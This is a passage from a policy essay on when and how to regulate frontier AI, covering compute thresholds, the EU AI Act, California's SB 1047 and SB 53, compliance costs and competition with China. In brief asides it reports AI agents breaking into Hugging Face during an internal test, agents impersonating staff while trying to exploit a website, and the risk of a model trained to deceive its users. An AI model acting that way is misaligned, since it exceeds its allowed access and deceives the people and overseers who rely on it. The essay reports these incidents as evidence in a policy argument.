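They also suggest that governments can catch an unnecessary rule quickly. The swine flu case supports this, but two of their other cases do not. Congress required a cancer warning on saccharin in 1977 and dropped it only in 2000. The FDA withdrew permission for irradiated bacon in 1968 and did not approve irradiation for another kind of food until the 1980s.

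A successful rule can look like a response to a false alarm, because the harm it prevents never appears. In 1987, governments agreed to restrict the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The restrictions will have prevented some 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts, according to United Nations estimates cited by the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013). Yet ozone depletion is on the list of 88 alleged false alarms that Hansen and Tickner reviewed. They could correctly classify it as a real risk because scientists had measured the damage to the ozone layer. If a regulator blocked an AI model and no pandemic followed, nobody could tell whether the model would have caused one, so a useless rule could be mistaken for a successful one.

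The study provides little evidence about the main form of the timing objection, because Hansen and Tickner would not count a law as a false alarm if the danger was real but the law targeted the wrong part of it.

### Nuclear power

America regulated nuclear power early. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required private companies to get a federal licence for a reactor, three years before the country's first large nuclear power station began operating. Critics say that growing fear and ever stricter rules then stopped utilities from building new plants and left the country dependent on coal and gas.

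Hansen and Tickner reply that the decline started before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. In September 1974 utilities were building or planning 191 plants and had delayed 57 of them by a year or more. Fourteen months later they had deferred 122 and cancelled nine. Inflation had made borrowing expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected.

This shows that the accident did not start the decline, but regulation may still have contributed to it. Safety and environmental rules were already becoming stricter in the early 1970s. A rule that adds two years to construction is especially expensive when interest rates are high, so the effects of regulation and interest rates are hard to separate.

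Estimates of how much regulation added to the cost of building nuclear plants differ widely. The physicist Bernard Cohen argued in 1990 that tightening safety rules had quadrupled the cost of a plant, on top of inflation. In a 2020 study of construction records, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs, such as supervising workers. The cost of containment buildings, the heavy structures around reactors, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. But rules can raise indirect costs too, for instance when builders have to redesign a half-finished plant, so regulation's share remains unsettled.

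Nuclear power is therefore a poor example of rules alone destroying an industry, but it does show the risk of changing requirements halfway through a large project. A frontier developer could face the same problem if a regulator changed the required tests after the company had spent billions of dollars on training.

### The internet

In 1997 the Clinton administration published a policy for electronic commerce under which private companies would lead and governments would avoid unnecessary restrictions. According to *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (2025), this approach is widely regarded as a major reason for the internet's rapid growth. The claim is plausible but hard to test, because we can't observe how the internet would have grown under stricter rules. The internet also benefited from falling computer prices and decades of government research.

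Critics now blame the same restraint for some of the internet's worst problems. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue that the failure to regulate search engines, app stores and data brokers led to concentrated markets and widespread corporate surveillance. AI companies now train their models on data from these markets and reach customers through them. Ramzanali and Lenhart think rules for a few frontier developers may be necessary but would not address these older problems, so they want a new expert agency with a much wider remit.

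The internet's designers built it for a small community of people who trusted each other, which left it with security weaknesses. In 1988 a graduate student released a program to count the machines on the network, but he lost control of it, and it compromised 5% to 10% of them within a day. Bommasani and colleagues say that officials responded to individual incidents but left the underlying weaknesses in place until they were too deeply embedded to remove. They put consumers' annual losses at 0.9% to 4.1% of GDP, which would be hundreds of billions of dollars, but also describe the cost to the country as "millions of dollars". Their point that early design flaws become hard to fix seems sound, but their cost estimate is unreliable.

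### What the California review concluded

Bommasani and colleagues draw three main lessons from their histories of the internet, tobacco and oil. The internet's history suggests that early design choices are hard to reverse, so governments should influence them while they can. The history of tobacco suggests that companies should disclose what they know about risks and that somebody independent should check it. The third lesson, from the oil industry, is that modelling can be good evidence before the harm arrives. Exxon's researchers predicted global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly called such forecasts speculative, and independent assessment could have brought that knowledge to governments much sooner.

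The review also describes three kinds of rules that worked without crippling an industry. Pesticide regulators reconsider their decisions as the science changes and can make exceptions in an emergency. Building codes specify details as small as the height of a stair, yet builders still put up houses every day. Seat belts, which federal law has required in new cars since 1968, save more than 8,900 lives a year.

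The researchers looked for moments when regulation could have changed the outcome. This is a sensible way to study how rules help, but it tends to miss rules that were unnecessary or harmful. Some commenters on the draft objected that it covered mostly policy successes and suggested other cases.

According to the review, a technology can thrive under regulation if, among other things, the rules do not impair its beneficial use. People can still use a car that has seat belts, but nobody can use a model that the government has blocked. These cases therefore support disclosure, independent checks and safeguards better than they support a power to block models. Drug approval is a closer precedent for that power.

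### Where the comparisons with AI hold

| Technology | Speed of change | Main companies | Recall | How the harm arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Years to develop each one | Many | Mostly possible | Patient by patient, often within weeks or months |
| Cigarettes | Slow | A few | Possible in principle | Over decades |
| Nuclear power | Years to build each plant | A few builders, many utilities | Operators can shut a plant down | Rarely, in one large accident |
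| The internet | Fast | Many | Impossible | Mostly builds up |
| Frontier AI | New models within months | A few | Possible for closed models only | Could build up or come all at once |

AI models change much faster than drugs, which weakens the comparison between them. A drug's chemistry stays the same after approval, so a trial that takes years remains useful for as long as doctors prescribe the drug. A two-year trial of a frontier model would end after several newer models had replaced it. Bommasani and colleagues make a similar point about seat belts, which took nearly a decade to go from invention to a federal requirement. They think society has only a fraction of that time for AI.

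The small number of frontier developers makes them easier to inspect than most industries. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. This is a fair answer to the claim that regulation always destroys competition, but it is weaker evidence about an industry with five or six leaders, where a rule that drove out two of them would change the whole market. Tobacco also shows that a few rich companies can fight a rule more effectively than thousands of restaurants could.

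AI differs most from older products in recall, which can be either easier or harder. In 1937 nearly all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists searched shops, homes and at least one grave for the poisonous elixir. They and their helpers recovered over 97% of the 240 gallons, but the rest killed more than 100 people. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 from all its customers at once, which no drug company could do with a drug, but no number of inspectors could collect every copy of an open-weight model.

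The most useful precedent depends on the kind of harm. Cyberattacks with AI could resemble drug accidents, in which early victims alert the government before the damage becomes catastrophic. The incidents of 2026 may already have provided that warning. An engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control over AI would be more like a reactor accident, where waiting for the first disaster before regulating means accepting that disaster. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes proposals to adopt a nuclear safety principle that would require developers to show that certain risks are below a fixed limit.

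Even nuclear engineers, who understood their machines far better than anyone understands a frontier model, had trouble estimating the odds of rare accidents. A 1975 government study put the chance of an accident like Three Mile Island between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25,000 per year of reactor operation. A regulator that set its limit at 1 in 1,000 could not have told from that range whether a reactor met it.

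## How early rules can miss their target

When Congress wrote the 1938 drug law, it knew that drugs were the danger it had to regulate. Legislators writing rules for frontier AI have to decide what is dangerous, how to recognise it before anyone has built it, and what its developer should do about it. Enough time has passed to check several of their early answers.

### What a compute threshold measures

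A model's training compute depends on its size and on how much text it is trained on. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations (FLOP) per parameter for every token, a piece of text slightly shorter than a word. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying these by six gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches Epoch AI's estimate.

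The developer picks both numbers before training starts, so it knows in advance which rules will apply. Bommasani and colleagues count this as a strength of the method, and add that the companies running the data centres may be able to check the figure. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) observes that even the few companies capable of frontier training runs do them only once or twice a year, so the duties rarely arise.

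But the threshold protects the public only if the models below it are harmless, as *The Closing Window* points out. Two hypothetical models show how that condition can fail. Training Model A, which has 500 billion parameters, on 40 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Training Model B, which has 100 billion parameters, on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Its developer then uses another 3 × 10^24 FLOP to reward it for reasoning its way to correct answers, for a total of 1.5 × 10^25. California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP covers A but not B.

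B may still be as capable as A. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the reasoning techniques that appeared around September 2024 let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from raw text. If A never had reasoning training, B has caught up with it. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so B can also write five times as much reasoning as A with the same amount of computing, and models like B usually do better when they reason for longer. The computing used to run a model doesn't count towards the threshold. Ansari (2026) found in *Beyond Training* that none of the European threshold, President Biden's revoked order and Britain's emerging code mentions the computing a model uses after training.

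B's developer could also have used distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. Suppose A generated 10 trillion of the tokens used to train B. Whether the threshold covers B then depends on what the law counts.

| What counts as training B | Total (FLOP) | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| B's own training | 1.5 × 10^25 | No |
| The same, plus A's work in writing the text | 2.5 × 10^25 | No |
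| The same, plus the training of A | 1.45 × 10^26 | Yes |

European law probably takes the middle option. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) cites a recital of the AI Act that counts the compute used for both synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, whereas Biden's order did not specify whether even fine-tuning counted. Ball and Ramakrishnan list harder questions, such as whether to count a training run that failed and had to restart, or how to treat a model that keeps learning after release. Legislators could answer all of these, but states might answer them differently, and developers would look for the most convenient reading.

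The software around a model can matter as much as the model. If B's developer runs 200 copies of B, gives each one tools and lets them divide up a task, the group can do things that a single copy cannot, even though B's training compute stays the same. OpenAI's agents were working together in a similar way when they broke into Hugging Face.

### Which models the thresholds cover

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above the European threshold of 10^25. It put only two above 10^26, one of them on a speculative estimate. The list included Mistral Large, which was well behind the frontier by then, but Epoch judged that OpenAI's small reasoning models were probably under 10^25. One of these, o3-mini, matched the full-sized o1 in mathematics and coding, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan.

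The European threshold misses DeepSeek's R1 even more clearly. R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and its base model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about a third of the training compute needed to reach the threshold. R1 alarmed American investors and officials in January 2025 because it came close to matching OpenAI's best public model.

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Above the EU's 10^25? | Above California's 10^26? |
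|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large (2024) | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| o1-mini (2024) | Probably below 10^25 | Probably not | No |
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | 3.3 × 10^24, plus some reasoning training | No | No |
| Grok-3 (February 2025) | 4.6 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Probably less than GPT-4.5 | Almost certainly | Unclear |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | About 10^27 | Yes | Yes |

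California's threshold may have missed GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP if OpenAI had kept scaling up as it did with earlier versions. Instead, it probably used less than GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI estimated used 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch's method is typically off by a factor of about two, so outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-5 was above or below the threshold.

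Epoch AI expected the largest training runs to start growing again, and they seem to have. The figure for Mythos is a rough estimate from the LessWrong discussion of *My picture of the present in AI*, and it assumes about 200,000 H100 chips running for three months. The thresholds therefore seem to cover the best models again, after perhaps a year and a half in which they missed some. They still miss smaller models that can do what the best ones could do about a year earlier.

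### How a fixed threshold comes to catch too much

Meanwhile, more and more ordinary models pass the same figure. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027. Its middle projection for 2030 was 235, with 61 if investment stalled and 528 if it boomed. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast 103 to 306 models above the European threshold by the end of 2028.

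California's legislators anticipated this in 2024 when they were considering SB 1047, and added a condition that a model must also have cost more than $100 million to train. On H100 chips, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours at typical efficiency. At $2 an hour, the run costs about $140 million and the bill would apply. Once computing prices halve, the same run costs $70 million and the bill would not apply. The condition would have kept the number of covered models down, but it would have exempted models because they were cheaper to train, even though the lower cost did not make them safer.

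A threshold could instead rise as the largest training runs grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates that a rule for every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would cover a steady 14 to 16 models. But a developer would then need to know the size of its rivals' largest run, which they may keep secret.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends counting the computing a model uses when it runs. This would catch models that do heavy reasoning, but also models that are simply popular. Model B would pass 10^26 operations after writing about 425 trillion tokens, whether or not the text was dangerous.

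Training compute works better as a first filter, with another test to decide what happens next. European law partly works this way, since a developer above the threshold can try to show that its model poses no systemic risk, according to the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge. Bommasani and colleagues likewise think that training compute may still be the best single measure of cost, but that no law should use it alone.

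### Europe's law and its changing object

In his July 2025 essay *A Moving Target*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht uses the European AI Act to argue that legislators keep writing rules for technology that has already changed. In his account, the drafters first regulated finished systems according to their use. When AI shifted to general-purpose models, legislators added a last-minute section with a compute threshold and pre-release duties. Developers then turned to longer reasoning and frequent small updates, which made that section "onerous and confusing", and a Code of Practice had to patch it.

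The official record mostly supports the first part of this story, since the 2021 proposal largely ignored general-purpose models. But "last-minute" is too strong, because the European Parliament's version already covered such models by July 2023, a year before the Act became law. Only the threshold came near the end of the negotiations.

The Act is also more flexible than Leicht suggests. Article 51 makes the threshold a presumption, counts all of a model's training compute, not just pretraining, and requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technology makes this necessary. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, as it could have done with R1.

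This flexibility has achieved little so far. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany were already pushing for a higher threshold in July 2025. The following April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to a change. Caputo (2025) predicted in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the threshold would matter more than the word "presumption" implies, because the AI Office cannot evaluate every model and needs some way to choose. He also pointed out that the Act regulates "models", although the danger may increasingly come from systems and agents built from them.

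Leicht admitted that he did not know whether a law should cover models, systems or companies, and he concluded that nobody knew enough for comprehensive regulation. He still supported transparency rules, partly because they would show officials which kind of AI they were dealing with.

### Models or uses

Some critics think that regulating models was the mistake and that Europe's original focus on uses was right. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, makes the best-known version of this argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He describes a model as a mathematical function that turns some numbers into other numbers. It does nothing until someone connects it to a system that can act, so "models cannot cause harm without being used". He also argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool is safe, just as no manufacturer can make a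 pen that can't be used to write a blackmail note.

Howard would therefore hold people responsible for harmful uses of AI. He would make them disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and require safety checks and audits for some of those connections. If AI could help someone misuse a DNA printer, he would rather secure the printers than restrict the world's computers.

But some dangers arise before any customer uses a model. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, agents in an outside company's safety evaluation tried to exploit Epoch AI's website in October 2026 and impersonated staff, but reached no private data.

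Howard could answer that the agents in those tests were in use. He defines use as making a model part of a system, and a model that can run commands on a computer with internet access seems to qualify. But then a law on uses would have to regulate how developers run their own tests, and it would look a lot like the developer rules he opposes. Andrš (2026) explains in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the AI Act can apply to models a company never releases, so European law may already cover such tests.

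Ball and Ramakrishnan add that users can do little about a fault that would form during training, such as a tendency to deceive. A hospital that buys access to a model cannot inspect how it was trained, and the model might deceive the hospital itself.

Rules on uses can also be very burdensome, because far more companies use AI than develop it. HB 1709, a bill Texas legislators considered until March 2025, would have required all but small businesses to write risk plans and impact assessments wherever AI materially affected people's access to jobs, insurance or similar services. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a firm might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, since an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. A court might have rejected this extreme reading, but employers would have had to worry about it. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*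 that the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that recently postponing them only bought time.

Rules on how AI is used make most sense when the user causes the harm and could prevent it, as with a bank that rejects loan applicants unfairly. They work badly when a model misbehaves in its developer's laboratory, or when the user is a criminal who will ignore requirements such as impact assessments.

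### Tests and paperwork that miss the risk

Even a law that covers the right companies can require the wrong things. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a yearly audit for bias. Lucas Wright and colleagues examined 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Employers could decide for themselves whether a tool influenced hiring enough for the law to apply, so outsiders could not tell which of the other 373 were breaking it.

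Frontier AI laws could create a worse incentive if legislators applied them only to models that have shown dangerous abilities, to avoid crude measures like compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers would then have a reason not to look for those abilities, at a time when most of what the public knows about them comes from developers' own research.

### SB 1047 and its veto

Critics said California's SB 1047 relied on a poor measure and set duties before anyone knew enough to do so. Its final version covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage, and get an outside audit every year from 2026. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The attorney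 general could have sued a developer whose breach of these duties led to such harm.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it considered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous. He also complained that it ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting. He wanted a solution "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", a phrase the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later quoted.

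OpenAI's o1-mini gave his first objection some support. It was a small model that outperformed many larger ones at coding, and SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. It came out 17 days before the veto, although Ball and Ramakrishnan place the release of the o1 models shortly after it.

Yet Newsom signed SB 53 a year later with the same threshold of 10^26, according to the National Law Review. The law firm ZwillGen reports that legislators acknowledged in the new law that smaller systems may become dangerous, and recommended that future laws consider more than computing power. An imperfect threshold does less damage in a transparency law, because a company covered by mistake mostly has to publish documents. Still, the reuse of the threshold suggests that it was not the main problem with SB 1047.

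The models in the most serious incidents of 2026 were probably all large enough for SB 1047 to cover, but the bill would probably not have prevented those incidents. It let developers choose their own tests, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had tested for what went wrong. The bill would still have required developers to report within 72 hours when a model acted on its own in a way that increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. SB 53 has a narrower reporting duty.

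The veto also delayed outside audits. SB 1047 would have required them from 2026, whereas Illinois's begin in 2028 and California still requires none. By September 2026 Amodei was asking for outside evaluators himself. Constantin (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that much of his plan was already law in Europe.

Defenders of the veto can say that no catastrophe has happened since. Polls in June and September 2026 also found no detectable increase in the share of American adults facing cyber incidents, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. This is some evidence that two years without SB 1047 did little harm to ordinary people, but it is weak evidence about rare disasters, which were the bill's subject. Events since 2024 have supported Newsom's criticism of how the bill chose its targets but also strengthened the case for its audits and incident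 reports.

### Regulating the whole company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose to avoid most arguments about models by regulating the company. Ball had already argued in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that AI changes too fast for a law to treat the model as its basic unit. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The research must aim at broadly capable models, so a bank that spends heavily on fraud detection would not count. This partly answers Bommasani and colleagues' worry that rules based on a company's size could catch big firms from other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

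Once a developer passes the threshold, its duties can cover everything risky that it does. A rule about models would miss a developer's failure to protect a secret training method from foreign spies. It could also miss the danger of two models used together. For example, a developer might have one model that is very good at acting independently but knows nothing about pathogens, and a weaker one trained on secret data about pathogens. An examiner who tested each model separately might approve both.

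The law would also not need to define a "new model", which is difficult when developers constantly adjust, combine and retrain old ones. Instead, a developer would report at regular intervals on any major new ability or dangerous tendency it had found in anything it was training, storing or running, and also before any decision likely to increase capability or risk substantially. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with banking, where a failure inside the firm can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Drugs, by contrast, rarely become more dangerous after they leave the factory, so it makes sense to approve them one at a time.

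A developer might try to split its research among several subsidiaries to stay under $1 billion. American law already has ways to treat related companies as one, and with so few companies at the frontier, an attempt would be easy to spot.

The $1 billion figure would also go out of date. Anthropic was already a frontier developer in 2023, when it spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure. Unless its other research costs exceeded $567 million, the rule would have missed it. By the third quarter of 2026, it was spending at an annual rate of almost $40 billion, some of it on serving customers rather than research. If other companies' budgets grow even half as fast, firms well behind the frontier will soon pass $1 billion. A regulator can supervise twenty companies more easily than 200 models. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending threshold to need less frequent changes than a compute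 threshold, which is plausible, but legislators would still have to revise it.

The proposal also leaves open what the rules would require. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention possible duties ranging from disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face. A law could therefore cover the right companies and still make them run useless tests.

The most serious gap is small firms with capable models. A company with $50 million could train something like Model B on a stronger model's outputs and have no duties. Caputo expected many more companies to reach the frontier if larger pretraining runs stopped yielding worthwhile gains, which would have made this gap much wider. The leaders' enormous spending since then suggests that staying at the frontier is still expensive, but matching last year's frontier costs much less.

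Open-weight models widen the gap. A large company that publishes its model's weights would have duties under this plan, but the people who download the model and strip out its safeguards would not. The best open-weight models are only about half a year behind the closed ones at hacking. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concluded that any new frontier capability would probably be available to everyone, without restrictions, in less than a year.

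Ball and Ramakrishnan concede they don't have a very good answer to this. If dangerous capabilities spread that widely, they would favor heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, and they warn that strict limits on who may possess a model would threaten personal liberty. They still think the largest developers would need rules of their own, because new dangers would probably appear there first.

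A law could also combine the triggers, covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion or trains a model above 10^26 FLOP. The maker of Model B would meet neither trigger. To cover that developer, a regulator would need a power like the European Commission's to designate individual models, and a way to find out which ones to designate. Finding out is fairly easy for open-weight models, since officials can download and test them without the developer's help, but by then anyone else can download them too.

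## Costs, advantages for large firms, and foreign competition

Even a law that targets the right danger costs money to obey. Large companies may find it easier to obey than small ones, and it may slow American developers but not Chinese ones. These objections apply no matter when a legislature acts, but their importance changes as the industry grows.

### What compliance would cost

Good estimates of what strict rules would cost a frontier developer are hard to find. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* expects a small fraction of the cost of development but gives no figure. A rough calculation suggests this is right for testing and paperwork. Employing 200 people at $500,000 a year each to run tests, write reports and answer auditors' questions would cost $100 million a year. That would add about 0.25% to the almost $40 billion a year that Anthropic now spends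 on computing and infrastructure. It would have added 23% to what Anthropic spent in 2023.

Waiting for approval could cost much more. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's revenue reached an annual rate of $65 billion in August, up from $47 billion in May, an increase of about $6 billion a month. Suppose a review delays the company's new model by a month, and sales hold steady until its release. If sales then jump immediately to where they would have been without the delay, the company loses about $250 million in revenue. If they stay a month behind, it loses nearly $6 billion in the first year.

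The second figure is probably far too high, because Anthropic's growth doesn't all come from its newest model. Its revenue rose quickly between May and August even though Fable 5 was off the market for almost three weeks in June. But the lower figure is still more than twice the yearly cost of the 200 staff, so a law that lets developers sell a model while auditors work is much cheaper than one that makes them wait.

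Accidents cause delays too. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August. A rule requiring developers to isolate their tests properly might have saved OpenAI time overall.

Customers also bear some of the cost. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) argues that most of the economic gain from AI will come from using it, because competition stops developers from keeping most of the value. It concludes that governments should worry more about barriers to using AI than about barriers to developing it. This is a good defence of audits, but it makes delay look worse, because everyone who would have used a better model has to wait for it.

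Abiri (2025) goes further, arguing in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that well-designed rules often speed up innovation. One of his examples is Britain's "regulatory sandbox", in which financial startups test products under supervision. It cut the average time to authorisation by 40%, and the firms that took part raised about 15% more money. But the sandbox helped firms through an existing approval process, so it doesn't show that creating such a process is faster than having none.

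Developers can more easily afford the staff and paperwork each year as their budgets grow, which favours waiting to regulate. But delaying a model's release by a month costs more as AI revenue grows, so a power to hold back models would have been cheaper to use in 2023 than it is now.

### The evidence from data-protection law

The best evidence on how a broad technology law affects new firms comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union began to enforce in May 2018. Economists have studied it closely because enforcement began on a single date and the law covered almost every business that handled Europeans' personal data.

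Rebecca Janssen and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 and estimated that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave, and that new arrivals fell by half. The estimates rely mainly on comparing the store before and after the law, so anything else that changed in 2018 could have affected them.

Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals for technology firms in Europe and America, and found that the number of European deals fell by about a quarter relative to American ones. This was a short-run effect, and some investors may only have been waiting to see how officials would enforce the law.

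Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites and the outside firms that supplied them with web technology, such as advertising and analytics. A week after the law took effect, the websites were using 15% fewer suppliers. They had mostly dropped small ones, so the market became 17% more concentrated, with Google and Facebook gaining share. The overall change had faded by the end of 2018, though it persisted in advertising.

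These results raise serious concerns about laws without a size threshold, such as California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) notes that AB 2013 applies to startups and open-source developers as well as frontier companies. The app study is much less relevant to a law covering half a dozen companies with billions of dollars each, since the maker of a small app would have no duties under it.

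The study of websites may apply better to AI, because it shows how customers behave when they are unsure about a rule. A hospital that knows little about AI law might buy only from a developer that has passed an official audit, even if the law exempts smaller developers from audits. A small developer that used the exemption would then save the cost of the audit but lose the sale.

Abiri cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who blames Europe's weakness in technology more on shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules and restrictive immigration than on digital regulation.

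### Who gains from a high bar

David Sacks accuses Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself. Sacks says Anthropic uses fear of AI to win rules that only it can easily follow, and that these rules would eliminate startups and open-source rivals.

Rules can give large firms an advantage. Suppose every developer has to spend $20 million a year on tests and audits. This is 0.05% of the budget of a company that spends $40 billion, but 10% of the budget of a startup that spends $200 million. A licence requirement creates a second barrier. If a startup has enough money for 18 months and waits three months for permission, it uses up a sixth of its money with nothing to sell, whereas a large company can keep earning money from its older models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* describes an even higher barrier, under which developers could buy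 the latest AI chips only if they had joined the regulatory scheme.

A law aimed at large firms can also hurt small ones, as happened in banking. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a response to risk-taking on Wall Street, raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, according to research that Abiri cites. About 90% of small banks reported higher compliance costs, and many stopped offering mortgages or other loans.

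Amodei answered Sacks and the investor Gavin Baker on X in August. He said Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow frontier companies and favour smaller competitors, and that many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget. He added that AI tends to concentrate economic power anyway, because training and running powerful models takes so much computing.

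Thresholds protect real newcomers well. Under the FRONTIER Act, a startup with revenue below $50 million would need no audit, and a few employees could write the reports the act still required.

The answer is weaker for companies in the middle. Once a developer passes the revenue and spending limits, it has to pay for the audit in full, although its sales may be a hundredth of Google's. It might sell itself to a larger company instead. An exemption for small companies also does not help a large open-weight developer, which could not comply with a requirement to withdraw a dangerous model. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open weights and deal with their specific risks, but this is only a general aim.

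Smaller developers complained in 2026, mainly about the voluntary federal framework that the White House presented in August. Nolan reports that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed it. The framework left out open-weight models, and some of their developers feared that customers would move to closed models, which would seem to have the government's approval. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

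These complaints are partly an argument for a statute, because a small company can plan for a published threshold but not for a secret one that officials have explained only to its largest rivals. However, Congress would have to pass the statute, and the same rivals lobby Congress.

It is hard to say whether early or late rules are more vulnerable to regulatory capture. If legislators write the rules early, many of the companies that would have challenged today's leaders will not exist yet to object. Waiting would give the leaders more money for lobbying and more to protect.

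### The argument about China

Sacks also objected that Amodei's "DMV for AI" would make American models wait for approval while China, which would not adopt the same constraints, pressed ahead. Senator Ted Cruz and Vice President JD Vance had made similar arguments in 2025.

Abiri calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it works only if three premises are true. A short period of faster, unregulated development must produce a lasting lead, rules must slow developers enough to matter, and reaching the frontier first must improve a country's security more than careless deployment harms it.

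#### Whether the lead lasts

Abiri supports the first premise with data from the Stanford AI Index. On a popular ranking in which people compare chatbots' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The lead shrank even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion.

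Those figures are old for this field, and chatbot rankings measure what users like more than what an army or a spy agency needs. More recent evidence is mixed. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate compares single sites, so it doesn't measure the two countries' total computing capacity. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia.

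Nolan describes open-weight models from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as "uncomfortably close to the American frontier". Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight model trails closed ones by six to seven months in hacking, which fits this description.

The two kinds of evidence are compatible, because a country with far more computing power can run many more copies of its models and try more experiments even if its rival copies each advance some months later. So America probably has a lasting advantage in how much AI it can use, but only a short lead in what its best model can do. Abiri mostly overlooks the advantage in quantity, while Sacks's argument about queues mostly concerns the lead in capability.

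#### Whether rules slow developers down

The effect of a delay depends on whether it happens once or keeps growing. If every American model waits 30 days before release, and developers keep working on the next one in the meantime, the whole schedule moves back by 30 days. A lead of six and a half months shrinks to five and a half and stays there. If rules instead slow development by 10%, the lead shrinks by three days every month and disappears in a little over five years, assuming that Chinese developers keep up their pace. The lead would also keep shrinking if the wait before release grew longer with each model.

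Sacks is therefore right to worry about queues, but a government can shorten them. In 1992, Congress let the US drug regulator charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers. The median review time fell from 26.6 months before that change to about 9.9 months under the rules in force since 2012, according to a study that Abiri cites. An AI agency would have to be much faster still, because a frontier model that waited ten months would be out of date by the time it went on sale.

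A review that limits employees' access to a model, as the voluntary federal framework does, could slow the next model too, because developers increasingly use their best models for research. A review that stopped only public sales would do less harm to the American lead, and the government could use the model for defence in the meantime.

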